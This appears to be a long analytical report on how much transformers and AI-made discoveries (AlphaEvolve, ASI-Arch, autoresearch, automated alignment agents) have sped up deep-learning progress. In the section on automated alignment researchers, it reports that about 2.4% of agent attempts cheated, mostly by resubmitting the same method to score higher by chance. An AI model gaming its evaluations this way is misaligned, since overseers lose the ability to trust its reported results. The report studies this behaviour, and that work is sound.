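Using one design in many fields also lets researchers share tools and findings. Software that speeds up attention for text can speed it up for images, and researchers who work on speech or proteins can start from methods that others have tested. The time this saves is hard to measure, but for images, researchers can at least compare the transformer with a strong rival design.

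*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that the Vision Transformer needed about two to four times less compute than ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, to reach the same average performance on five datasets. At the earlier pace of 0.8 halvings a year, that saving equals 1.3 to 2.5 years of progress.

Convolutional networks later caught up with vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a redesigned convolutional network that performed as well as or better than transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a very large collection of labelled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. After further training on ImageNet, their networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts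 of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

Even vision transformers may not need standard attention. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that versions with linear attention improved with size at about the same rate as those with standard attention. The transformer's direct effect on image recognition therefore looks like a one-off gain that competing architectures later matched. But if engineers improved convolutional networks using what they learned from transformers, part of that catching up is also an effect of the transformer.

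### Rivals in language modelling

Transformers have kept a clearer lead in text. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote between two models' answers. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) knew of no model in the site's top ten on 2 October 2025 that used an alternative to full attention. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single website and some leading developers keep their designs secret.

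By 13 May 2026, hybrids had reached the top 5 in the Arena's ranking for web development and the top 20 for text. But these models combine full attention with forms of attention that need less compute, such as sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with the most recent ones. That is still self-attention, so the new rankings aren't evidence that transformers are losing their lead.

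#### xLSTM

Rankings also reflect budgets and data as well as architecture, so experiments at equal compute are more informative. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that trains in parallel, with a transformer built like Meta's Llama 2 in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They did 672 training runs on the same web text, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every compute budget.

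Much of the xLSTM's advantage over the transformer seems to come from avoiding the compute that attention requires. When Beck and colleagues divided compute optimally between model size and data, xLSTMs and transformers of equal size had nearly the same loss. The xLSTM needed less compute at a given size, so the same compute budget could train a larger model.

That saving depends on the text length T and the model's width d, which is how many numbers represent each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters and uses each in two operations per token, for a total of 24d². Attention compares the average token with T/2 earlier ones at about 4d operations each, which adds 2Td. The extra cost as a fraction of the rest is

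2Td/(24d²) = T/(12d)

The main experiments used a text length T of 8,192. At that length, the extra computation is 89% for a model of width 768 and 17% for one of width 4,096. An architecture whose only advantage is avoiding this computation should therefore lose some of that advantage as models get wider, unless developers also use longer texts.

Beck and colleagues helped develop the xLSTM and adapted the training recipe from one of their xLSTM models, so the transformer may not have performed as well as it could. They also measured only loss, not performance on tasks.

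#### Olmo Hybrid

Merrill and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They started with Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer that already uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer. Compute per token was about the same, so the compute-equivalent gains are roughly 1.5 and 2.

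Gated DeltaNet is a version of linear attention that can overwrite its memory. In the notation used earlier for linear attention, its rule is

Sₜ = αₜ(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector, and the network sets α and β between 0 and 1 for each token. The part in brackets changes only what the memory holds under the key k. If β is near 0, the old entry stays. If β is 1/2, the old entry is erased before the new value is added, and as β approaches 1, the old entry's sign flips. Flipping signs helps the layer track values that alternate, such as a variable that a program repeatedly turns on and off.

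Merrill and colleagues tested this ability with short programs. When a model had to follow a long series of updates, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly, while the pure Gated DeltaNet model stayed nearly perfect. When it had to look up one entry in a long list, the transformer was almost perfect, while the pure Gated DeltaNet model's accuracy fell to 68%. On tasks that needed both, only the hybrid remained essentially perfect.

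The hybrid also did better on long texts. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, but it also used a different method of extending the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the change of architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was slightly ahead.

#### MiniMax and retrieval

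Hybrids can lose their advantage in larger models. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports that the company's hybrid of linear and full attention matched full attention on the standard tests of the time but had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. MiniMax therefore went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model.

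MiniMax also tried a hybrid with sliding-window attention. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid and the full-attention version both scored 99 on two retrieval tasks, but at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 on another task and the hybrid scored 72. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* called the findings definitive. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives a more balanced account, noting that the hybrid did better on some tests after fine-tuning. Scholak (2025), whose own team builds hybrids, argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax never claimed efficient attention was dead. The experiment compared two forms of self-attention, so it gives little information about rivals to the transformer.

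Retrieval is still a good reason to keep some attention layers. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proves, assuming a common conjecture about computation, that some document-similarity tasks cannot be solved by any method whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the input length, though a single-layer transformer can solve them. The proof concerns worst cases, so it does not imply that faster methods make worse predictions on ordinary text.

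Models with added attention layers may still have weaknesses. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of several such hybrids could reliably combine two facts, but gives no details of those runs.

#### Hybrids in released models

Developers have released hybrids despite these problems. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested two of them. One, a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. The other, Falcon-H1, runs attention and a state-space model side by side in every layer. In Jamba and IBM's Granite, one layer in eight is an attention layer, a ratio that *M²RNN* (2026) calls common practice in production. Developers have also trained a model with this ratio and hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*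 (2026).

### Interpreting a tie at equal compute

If a rival architecture matches the transformer's loss at equal compute, developers could switch to it today and give up little on this measure. But the result doesn't tell us how much the transformer has contributed, because developers did not have this rival in 2017. Existing rivals also borrow from the transformer. Olmo Hybrid keeps most of Olmo 3's design, including queries, keys and values, and the xLSTM alternates its memory layers with the same kind of small network that transformers use. Both also benefit from years of work on training transformers.

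The choice of alternative matters even more here than it did for the wording of the question. The transformer is a large improvement over the LSTMs of 2017, but it may now need 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the best hybrid of 2026. This suggests that developers who stay with pure transformers are giving up some progress.

Two models with the same average loss can also differ in ability. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) investigates which tokens each design predicts better, since attention should help with copying from earlier text and recurrence with tracking a changing state. If copying matters for only a few tokens, a model could fail at it with little effect on its average loss, even though a programmer using the model to edit a long file would notice the failure immediately.

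Small experiments often can't distinguish a tie from a useful advantage. Besides the large run, Merrill and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters under matched conditions and extrapolated the results to 10²² FLOP. The projected loss was 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. By a rough conversion from their fitted curves, the hybrid might need anywhere from about one-eighth to about twice as much compute as the transformer.

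Their exponents were statistically indistinguishable too. They fitted the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the unavoidable loss. With the best division of compute, the part above E falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). That works out at 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid, so the transformer's curve is, if anything, slightly steeper. Merrill and colleagues nevertheless project that the hybrid's savings in compute will grow with scale. With these exponents, that can happen only if the fit gives the hybrid a lower E, which is hard to estimate from small models. It is safer to treat the hybrid's advantage as a one-off gain for now.

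### Reasoning training and the faster pace since 2024

Neither the transformer nor the growth in training compute easily explains why progress sped up in 2024. Transformers had already dominated language modelling for years. Training compute has grown at a steady rate of roughly fivefold a year since 2020, which can explain steady progress but not an acceleration.

Reasoning training fits the date better. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the scores of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

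Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more training compute a model without reasoning training would need to match one with it. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 from GPT-4o. The researchers fitted a curve relating compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

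Epoch AI thinks this gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That is reasonable if the transformer's gain is about 7, but not if it is 61 or 352. The comparison is also uneven because the estimate counts only training compute. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering, which made its output 10 to 20 times as long, and the estimate leaves out that extra compute.

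The main objection is that reasoning models arrived too late. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break is April 2024, five months before reasoning models were released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* adds that several models without reasoning training are already on METR's faster trend.

Part of this mismatch could come from the fitting method. Epoch AI's fitted line for the index was at about 129.5 points in April 2024 and would have reached about 133 in mid-September at the old pace. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1-mini, released that month, a score of 136.6. The fit cannot represent a sudden jump of 3.5 points in September, but a steeper slope from April reaches almost the same level by then. The fitting method doesn't explain the earlier models on METR's faster trend, so reasoning training is probably the largest cause of the speed-up but not the only one. Developers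 also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering at about the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes.

Reasoning training doesn't seem to depend on the transformer. This training requires models to generate very long texts, which recurrent designs do efficiently. With an input of 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM that Beck and colleagues tested took less time per new token than their smallest transformer. Attention may still help a model use earlier parts of its reasoning, but I think the architecture contributed little to the break in 2024.

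Some of these causes may soon weaken. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that if larger reinforcement-learning runs drive current progress, developers can probably keep scaling them up at this pace for only about another year. If longer reasoning is the main cause, progress may soon return to its earlier pace. The article also predicts that growth in compute will slow after 2030, when sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars. This slowdown would remove most of the acceleration a steeper scaling law could provide.

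### Whether a shared design narrows research

The transformer could also slow progress by drawing researchers away from better ideas. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, has complained that work on transformers crowds out other research. A news story about him is headlined *'Attention is all you need' coauthor says he's 'sick' of transformers*. One reader of the story joked that the field had become profitable too early and was now stuck with the transformer for two decades.

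In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. LSTMs arguably lost this way, because they process a sequence one step at a time, which suits graphics chips badly. Engineers then write faster software for the winning design, so a new design has to compete without equally fast software. Fichtl and colleagues also argue that the mature software for transformers makes it hard to switch to another architecture.

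The newer recurrent designs are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. They run at chips' full speed by using the same kind of large matrix multiplications as transformers, and developers can insert them into an existing transformer a few layers at a time. Engineers can even convert some trained transformers into recurrent models without retraining them from scratch. MiniMax was able to build a working hybrid but gave it up because of its test results.

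Some concentration on the current architecture is also worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because effort spent searching for new architectures can't go toward improving the current one. Suppose the field finds a better architecture every 20 years if it spends 5% of its effort on the search, and every 5 years if it spends 20%. The extra 15% of effort yields 0.15 more discoveries each year but gives up 0.15 years of ordinary progress. It is worthwhile only if each discovery is worth more than one year of ordinary progress.

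At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, a year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of three. Olmo Hybrid's gain of 1.5 to 2 times is less than a year's progress, but even the lowest estimate of the transformer's gain over older designs, about 7 times, is more. How much the field loses by concentrating on transformers therefore depends on whether undiscovered designs would bring gains closer to the hybrid's or to the transformer's. Dubach quotes Sam Altman betting on another improvement as large as the transformer's over LSTMs, which would favour a wider search.

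### An experiment that separates the causes

Existing comparisons usually change several things at once. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer adds attention between all tokens and allows parallel training, and developers often introduce better data and training methods at the same time. Four designs would separate the effect of attention from that of parallel training.

| | No attention | Attention |
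|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | LSTM | LSTM with attention, as in GNMT |
| Parallel training | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer |

Researchers would train each design with the data and methods of 2017 and again with those of 2026. They would use texts of at least 1,024 tokens and compute budgets of 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, with five model sizes at each budget. For each set of methods, every design would get 20 tuning runs at each of the two smallest budgets. The whole experiment would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, a seventh of what Beck and colleagues used for their study.

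If the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer's gain over the plain LSTM should grow about 5.5-fold as the LSTM's training compute rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹, whereas the gain should stay constant if the exponents are equal. An error of 0.01 in the measured loss changes the gain by only about 10%, so these results could easily be told apart in the experiment.

If the LSTM with attention scales as steeply as the transformer, the transformer's growing advantage comes from attention, which is older than the transformer. If Gated DeltaNet scales just as steeply, that advantage doesn't require attention. If the LSTM nearly catches up with the transformer when trained with the methods of 2026, earlier estimates overstated the transformer's contribution by including gains from better engineering.

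The researchers should record chip-hours as well as FLOP, because FLOP does not measure the benefit of parallel training. A design could need the same number of FLOP as the transformer but ten times as many chip-hours, and a developer with a fixed budget would then choose the transformer.

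## Judging discoveries that transformer models make in deep learning

If transformer models speed up deep-learning research, part of the effect should be visible in particular discoveries, such as a faster program or a better architecture that a model found. Researchers have reported several such discoveries since 2025. These reports show that language models can do useful parts of the work, but the savings known so far are small. The best-known saving, a 1% cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models, equals about three days of algorithmic progress if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

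### A test in five steps

A forecaster who reads about such a discovery can take these steps:

1. Separate what the model did from what people supplied. People usually choose the problem, write the program that scores the answers, and provide starting code and hints. The model that ran the search must also count as a transformer.
2. Compare the result with a search that uses no language model but has the same budget, starting point and freedom to make changes. Random search is the minimum, and a good conventional search method is better.
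3. Check whether the discovery still works in larger models, over several training runs, and on tests that played no part in the search.
4. Find out who uses it. A developer who builds it into an expensive training run loses money if it fails.
5. Convert the saving into a compute-equivalent gain, after allowing for the cost of the search and any loss of training speed.

It is reasonable to count a discovery as evidence for the research effect if it passes the first two steps and either the third or the fourth. The fifth step determines how much the discovery should change a forecast. Reports most often leave out the second step. Without it, a real and useful discovery can still be weak evidence about transformers, because an older method might have found it too.

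### Searches before language models

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran the 2016 neural architecture search described earlier. Their controller, an LSTM, wrote each design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. When a design reached accuracy R, they adjusted the controller's parameters in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log p

Here p is the probability that the controller had given to that list of choices, ∇ log p is the direction that raises p fastest, and b is the average accuracy of recent networks. If recent networks averaged 90%, the controller became more likely in the next round to repeat the choices behind a network that reached 92%, and less likely to repeat those behind one that reached 88%. The best of the 12,800 networks classified small images about as accurately as the best human designs.

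This search fails the first step because an LSTM ran it, and the earlier objection to the Metaculus question rests on that fact. The whole field had trouble with the second step. In 2019, Li and Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a popular successor to this search that needs much less compute.

Two later Google projects, the Evolved Transformer (2019) and Primer (2021), used evolutionary search to improve the transformer. The researchers started from a standard transformer, made random changes, trained the results, and made further changes to the best ones. No transformer model proposed the changes, so these projects aren't evidence for the research effect either, but they show how much a search without a language model can achieve. Primer's main changes were squaring the output of an activation function and adding a small convolution after the queries, keys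 and values. The Primer paper reported a fourfold saving in training compute at 500 million parameters. Nvidia later used the squared activation in its Nemotron-4 models, though most developers chose other functions.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of single numbers. For two 4 × 4 matrices, the schoolbook method needs 64 and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. DeepMind turned the search into a single-player game and used reinforcement learning to train a network to play it. The network used self-attention, so AlphaTensor passes the first step even though it was not a language model. It found a method with 47 multiplications, but only for binary arithmetic, which doesn't help with training ordinary neural networks. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) says DeepMind conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end, because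 its researchers could not extend it to other problems.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini kernel

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how it works. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. From a database of earlier attempts, the system picks one program to edit and several others as examples. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a Gemini model for edits. It then runs and scores the edited program, adds it to the database, and repeats. A small, fast model suggests many edits, and a larger one occasionally suggests better ones.

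One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices has to divide them into blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% saving in training time are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Making the kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 18.7%, and 18.7% of 5.3% is about 1%. VentureBeat quotes a DeepMind researcher giving both figures, and Google Cloud repeats them, but all of these statements come from Google.

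The Gemini result passes the first step because language models wrote the new rule, although people chose the problem and the scoring. It also passes the fourth because Google used the rule to train Gemini. It is weakest on the second step, because the 23% improvement is over a rule that engineers wrote, and a conventional search might also have beaten that rule.

### How many 1% savings make an acceleration

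If training takes 1% less time, the same chips can do 1/0.99, or 1.0101, times as much training. That is the compute-equivalent gain. Gains multiply, so the number of discoveries needed to reach a total gain F is

n = ln F / ln(1/(1 − s))

where s is the saving from each one. For a normal year's gain of 3 and a saving of 1%, n is 1.0986/0.01005, or about 109. One such discovery is therefore worth 1/109 of a year, a little over three days.

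A 50% faster pace means a yearly gain of 5.2 times instead of 3 times. If ordinary progress continues to supply the factor of 3, new discoveries have to supply another factor of 1.73. The table rounds the number of discoveries up to a whole number.

| Saving in training time from each discovery | Discoveries equal to a normal year | Extra discoveries a year for a 50% faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 55 |
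| 5% | 22 | 11 |
| 20% | 5 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

Transformer models would also have to keep making discoveries. If they made 55 in one year and none afterwards, the field would get a one-off gain. If they made eleven a year, progress would be 10% faster, but current estimates of the yearly gain are far too uncertain to show a change that small.

A faster kernel does the same calculations in less time, so judges assessing its effect on research would miss the speedup unless they count chip-hours as well as FLOP.

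Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, gives no new figure for Gemini's training time but reports a much larger saving at the payments company Klarna, which used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. At a rate of threefold a year, a doubling is worth about seven and a half months of progress. But Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, so leading developers are unlikely to save as much.

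### Criticisms of AlphaEvolve and the replies

Davis complained of selective reporting. The AlphaEvolve team tried more than 50 mathematical problems but published the statements of only the 13 on which it beat the best known solution. The team also didn't report how much human time, how much computing or how many attempts the results took. It said it omitted the ties because they would add clutter, which Davis called a lame excuse. However, the team did report that it tied the best known solution on about 75% of the problems and improved on it on about 20%. Team members and outside mathematicians later applied the system to 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), so its successes don't depend on a few lucky cases.

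Selective reporting matters less for the Gemini saving, because the 1% would still be real even if the system had failed on a hundred other kernels. But a forecaster estimating how many such discoveries to expect each year also needs to know about the failures.

Davis also doubted the importance of AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. These multiplications can involve complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes three real ones. Multiplying two real matrices this way could therefore take as many as 144 real multiplications, compared with 49 using Strassen's algorithm. Novikov and colleagues claim an improvement only for complex matrices. That improvement is genuine, but it is unlikely to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks.

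Judging a discovery also means deciding how much of the credit belongs to the people who set up the search. DeepMind says its researchers could set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both can be true if a first attempt is quick to set up but rarely good enough.

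*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured how much a problem's formulation affects search results. On one problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and the other systems improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem by hand, every search method they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

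They also compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method, which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

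This comparison shows that the evolutionary machinery adds little. It isn't evidence against language models, because both simple methods use one. To measure what the transformer adds, researchers would have to keep the search and remove the language model.

### Architecture searches run by language models

Zoph and Le's controller could only choose from options that people had defined. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. Its system, ASI-Arch, looked for improvements to DeltaNet, a linear-attention design related to the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid. In each round, one language model proposed a change and wrote the code, using earlier results and about 150 notes on published research. Other language models trained the network, fixed errors, and analysed the results for use in the next round.

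ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 of them as state of the art. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average across 14 tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba-2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

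Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from noise. Gated DeltaNet, which was designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly because of one test of yes-or-no questions. The five designs' average lead over DeltaNet also shrank from 0.77 points on the tests used during the search to 0.29 on six others.

A rough calculation suggests a modest saving in compute. The best design had a perplexity of 15.77 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.00 for DeltaNet, so its loss was about 2.7% lower. Using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, DeltaNet would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match that loss. But the five designs processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second in training, which reduces the gain to between 1.2 and 1.4 times. This gain is relative to DeltaNet, and a standard transformer might be harder to beat.

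*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the paper under its original title, "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", which refers to the program that beat the world's best Go players with moves that surprised experts. Xu and colleagues' own analysis fits that comparison poorly. They had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, and it attributed 52% to the human literature, 38% to earlier experiments and 10% to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, the share from original thought was 7%. Xu and colleagues argue that relying on proven ideas is desirable in such a specialised field, and that human researchers make progress in the same way. This is a fair reply for the research effect, since a cheaper model is equally useful whether or not the idea behind it is new.

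A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues didn't compare ASI-Arch with random changes of the kind that produced Primer. They tested it against OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve. Each system made 120 attempts, and 37% of ASI-Arch's and 8% of OpenEvolve's produced a usable design. Both systems use language models, so the test can't show whether random changes would have done as well.

Independent replication would help too. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports 1,773 rounds and 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, but these numbers are identical to those from the earlier search, which suggests that it is the same search. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a separate search with stronger baselines, including Gated DeltaNet and a newer version of it. That search tested only 63 candidates, so its best result is less likely to be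 due to chance. The best design adds a second, simpler memory that learns first, so that the main memory only has to correct the remaining error. The paper reports that this design kept its advantage at 1.3 billion parameters.

As for adoption, the hybrids that Alibaba, IBM and others have released use recurrent layers that people designed.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system that runs on a single chip. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats this overnight (Karpathy, 2026). Data Science Dojo reports that about 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day run produced around 20 improvements.

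Autoresearch is the only case here where researchers have taken the second step properly. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine search methods the same starting point and 24 hours on the same kind of chip, with three runs each. The conventional methods adjusted 14 settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, while the agent could change any of the training code. The table gives the average best loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

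| Search method | Best loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.991 | |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| CMA-ES, conventional | 0.9785 | 0.013 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| TPE, conventional | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

TPE looks for settings that good runs have in common and bad runs lack. It tied with the agent, which improved results almost four times as much as random search did. A forecaster who compared the agent only with random search would therefore have greatly overestimated the language model's contribution.

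The combined method is better evidence that language models help. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and shifts it towards those that work. In the combined method, the language model receives this distribution and proposes the settings in 30% of trials. This method beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, though with only three runs of each method this could still be luck.

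Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time the language models took to produce their answers, which favours the agent, but people had to set sensible ranges for the conventional methods. Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, so the tie may not last. The networks had only about 50 million parameters, and the study did not test whether the improvements carry over to larger ones.

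A method's starting point can mislead as much as the baseline it is compared with. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that a language model seemed to tune models of tabular data very efficiently only because it began with good default settings. Conventional search given the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

An agent that only adjusts numerical settings competes with cheap existing tools. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) makes this point in its introduction, although its title claims that agents do more. The cases that matter for research progress are those where an agent makes a change that no conventional search could have tried.

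### Automated alignment researchers

Post-training methods are one such case, because it is hard to list every possible method for a conventional search. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. Two of the three researchers were working with Anthropic.

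For each kind, five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a survey of the literature and a shared leaderboard, then writes a short paper describing a new method. Another model checks the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scores it on three to five tests. A method's score is the geometric mean of the improvements, so it must improve on every test to score above zero. The researchers also reject methods that damage general abilities.

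For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents cost about $130 for that time at $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, while a researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They could learn from their results, but the researchers could not revise their ideas. Each winning method was also the best of roughly 150, while people supplied only about four ideas per problem. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result not as a direct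 comparison but as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match.

The methods also worked outside the search, so luck doesn't fully explain their success. On all ten problems, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents didn't depend on people for ideas either, since they did no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 where they chose their own direction.

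About 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts from their reported results.

This work passes the first and third steps, and the human baseline partly substitutes for the second. Adoption is less clear. In an early trial, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a behaviour test, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The fifth step hardly applies, because better behaviour doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. For the same reason, a forecast question about algorithmic progress wouldn't count these discoveries even if every developer used them.

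*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects more generally that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this danger by choosing problems with established tests, but acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check. Improvements in training efficiency are easier to verify because anyone with enough chips can measure the loss.

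In deep learning, getting enough trials may be the bigger obstacle. Autoresearch tests an idea in five minutes, the alignment agents take about half an hour, and ASI-Arch's small-scale search used about six GPU-hours per candidate. But some improvements appear only in large training runs, and no developer can afford hundreds of those.

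## Measuring how much AI speeds up deep-learning research

AI systems write most of the code at some leading developers, but nobody has directly measured how much this speeds up progress in deep learning. METR's examination of Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest. It suggests that AI made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, although its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024.

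### Code, tasks, researchers and the field

Four quantities are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the speed of a single task, a researcher's output, and the field's rate of progress. Each of the first three can rise steeply while the next barely changes.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives self-reported figures for the first three. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share could rise without any increase in output if Claude only wrote code that the engineers would otherwise have written themselves.

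The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if Claude wrote exactly 80% of those lines, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to write in total, and they are unlikely to be writing more by hand than before. Anthropic explains in its footnotes that its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files generated automatically by other programs. It also says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since engineers can add more lines without getting more done.

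To measure speedup on a single task, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small neural network and asks the model to make it run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The factor of 52 measures the program's speedup, not the researcher's. It also depends on how inefficient the starting program was, so it doesn't predict savings in real training runs.

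A researcher's output also depends on the rest of the job, such as reading, planning and waiting for results. The pace of the field depends on compute, the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining ideas as well. The second draft question in this report is about output per researcher, and the third is about the pace of the field.

### Why instant coding makes research only 1.43 times as fast

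Suppose that a share p of research time goes to work that AI makes s times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time then takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup from accelerating one task is limited by the time the other tasks take. If coding takes 30% of research time and becomes instant, the other 70% remains, so research runs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

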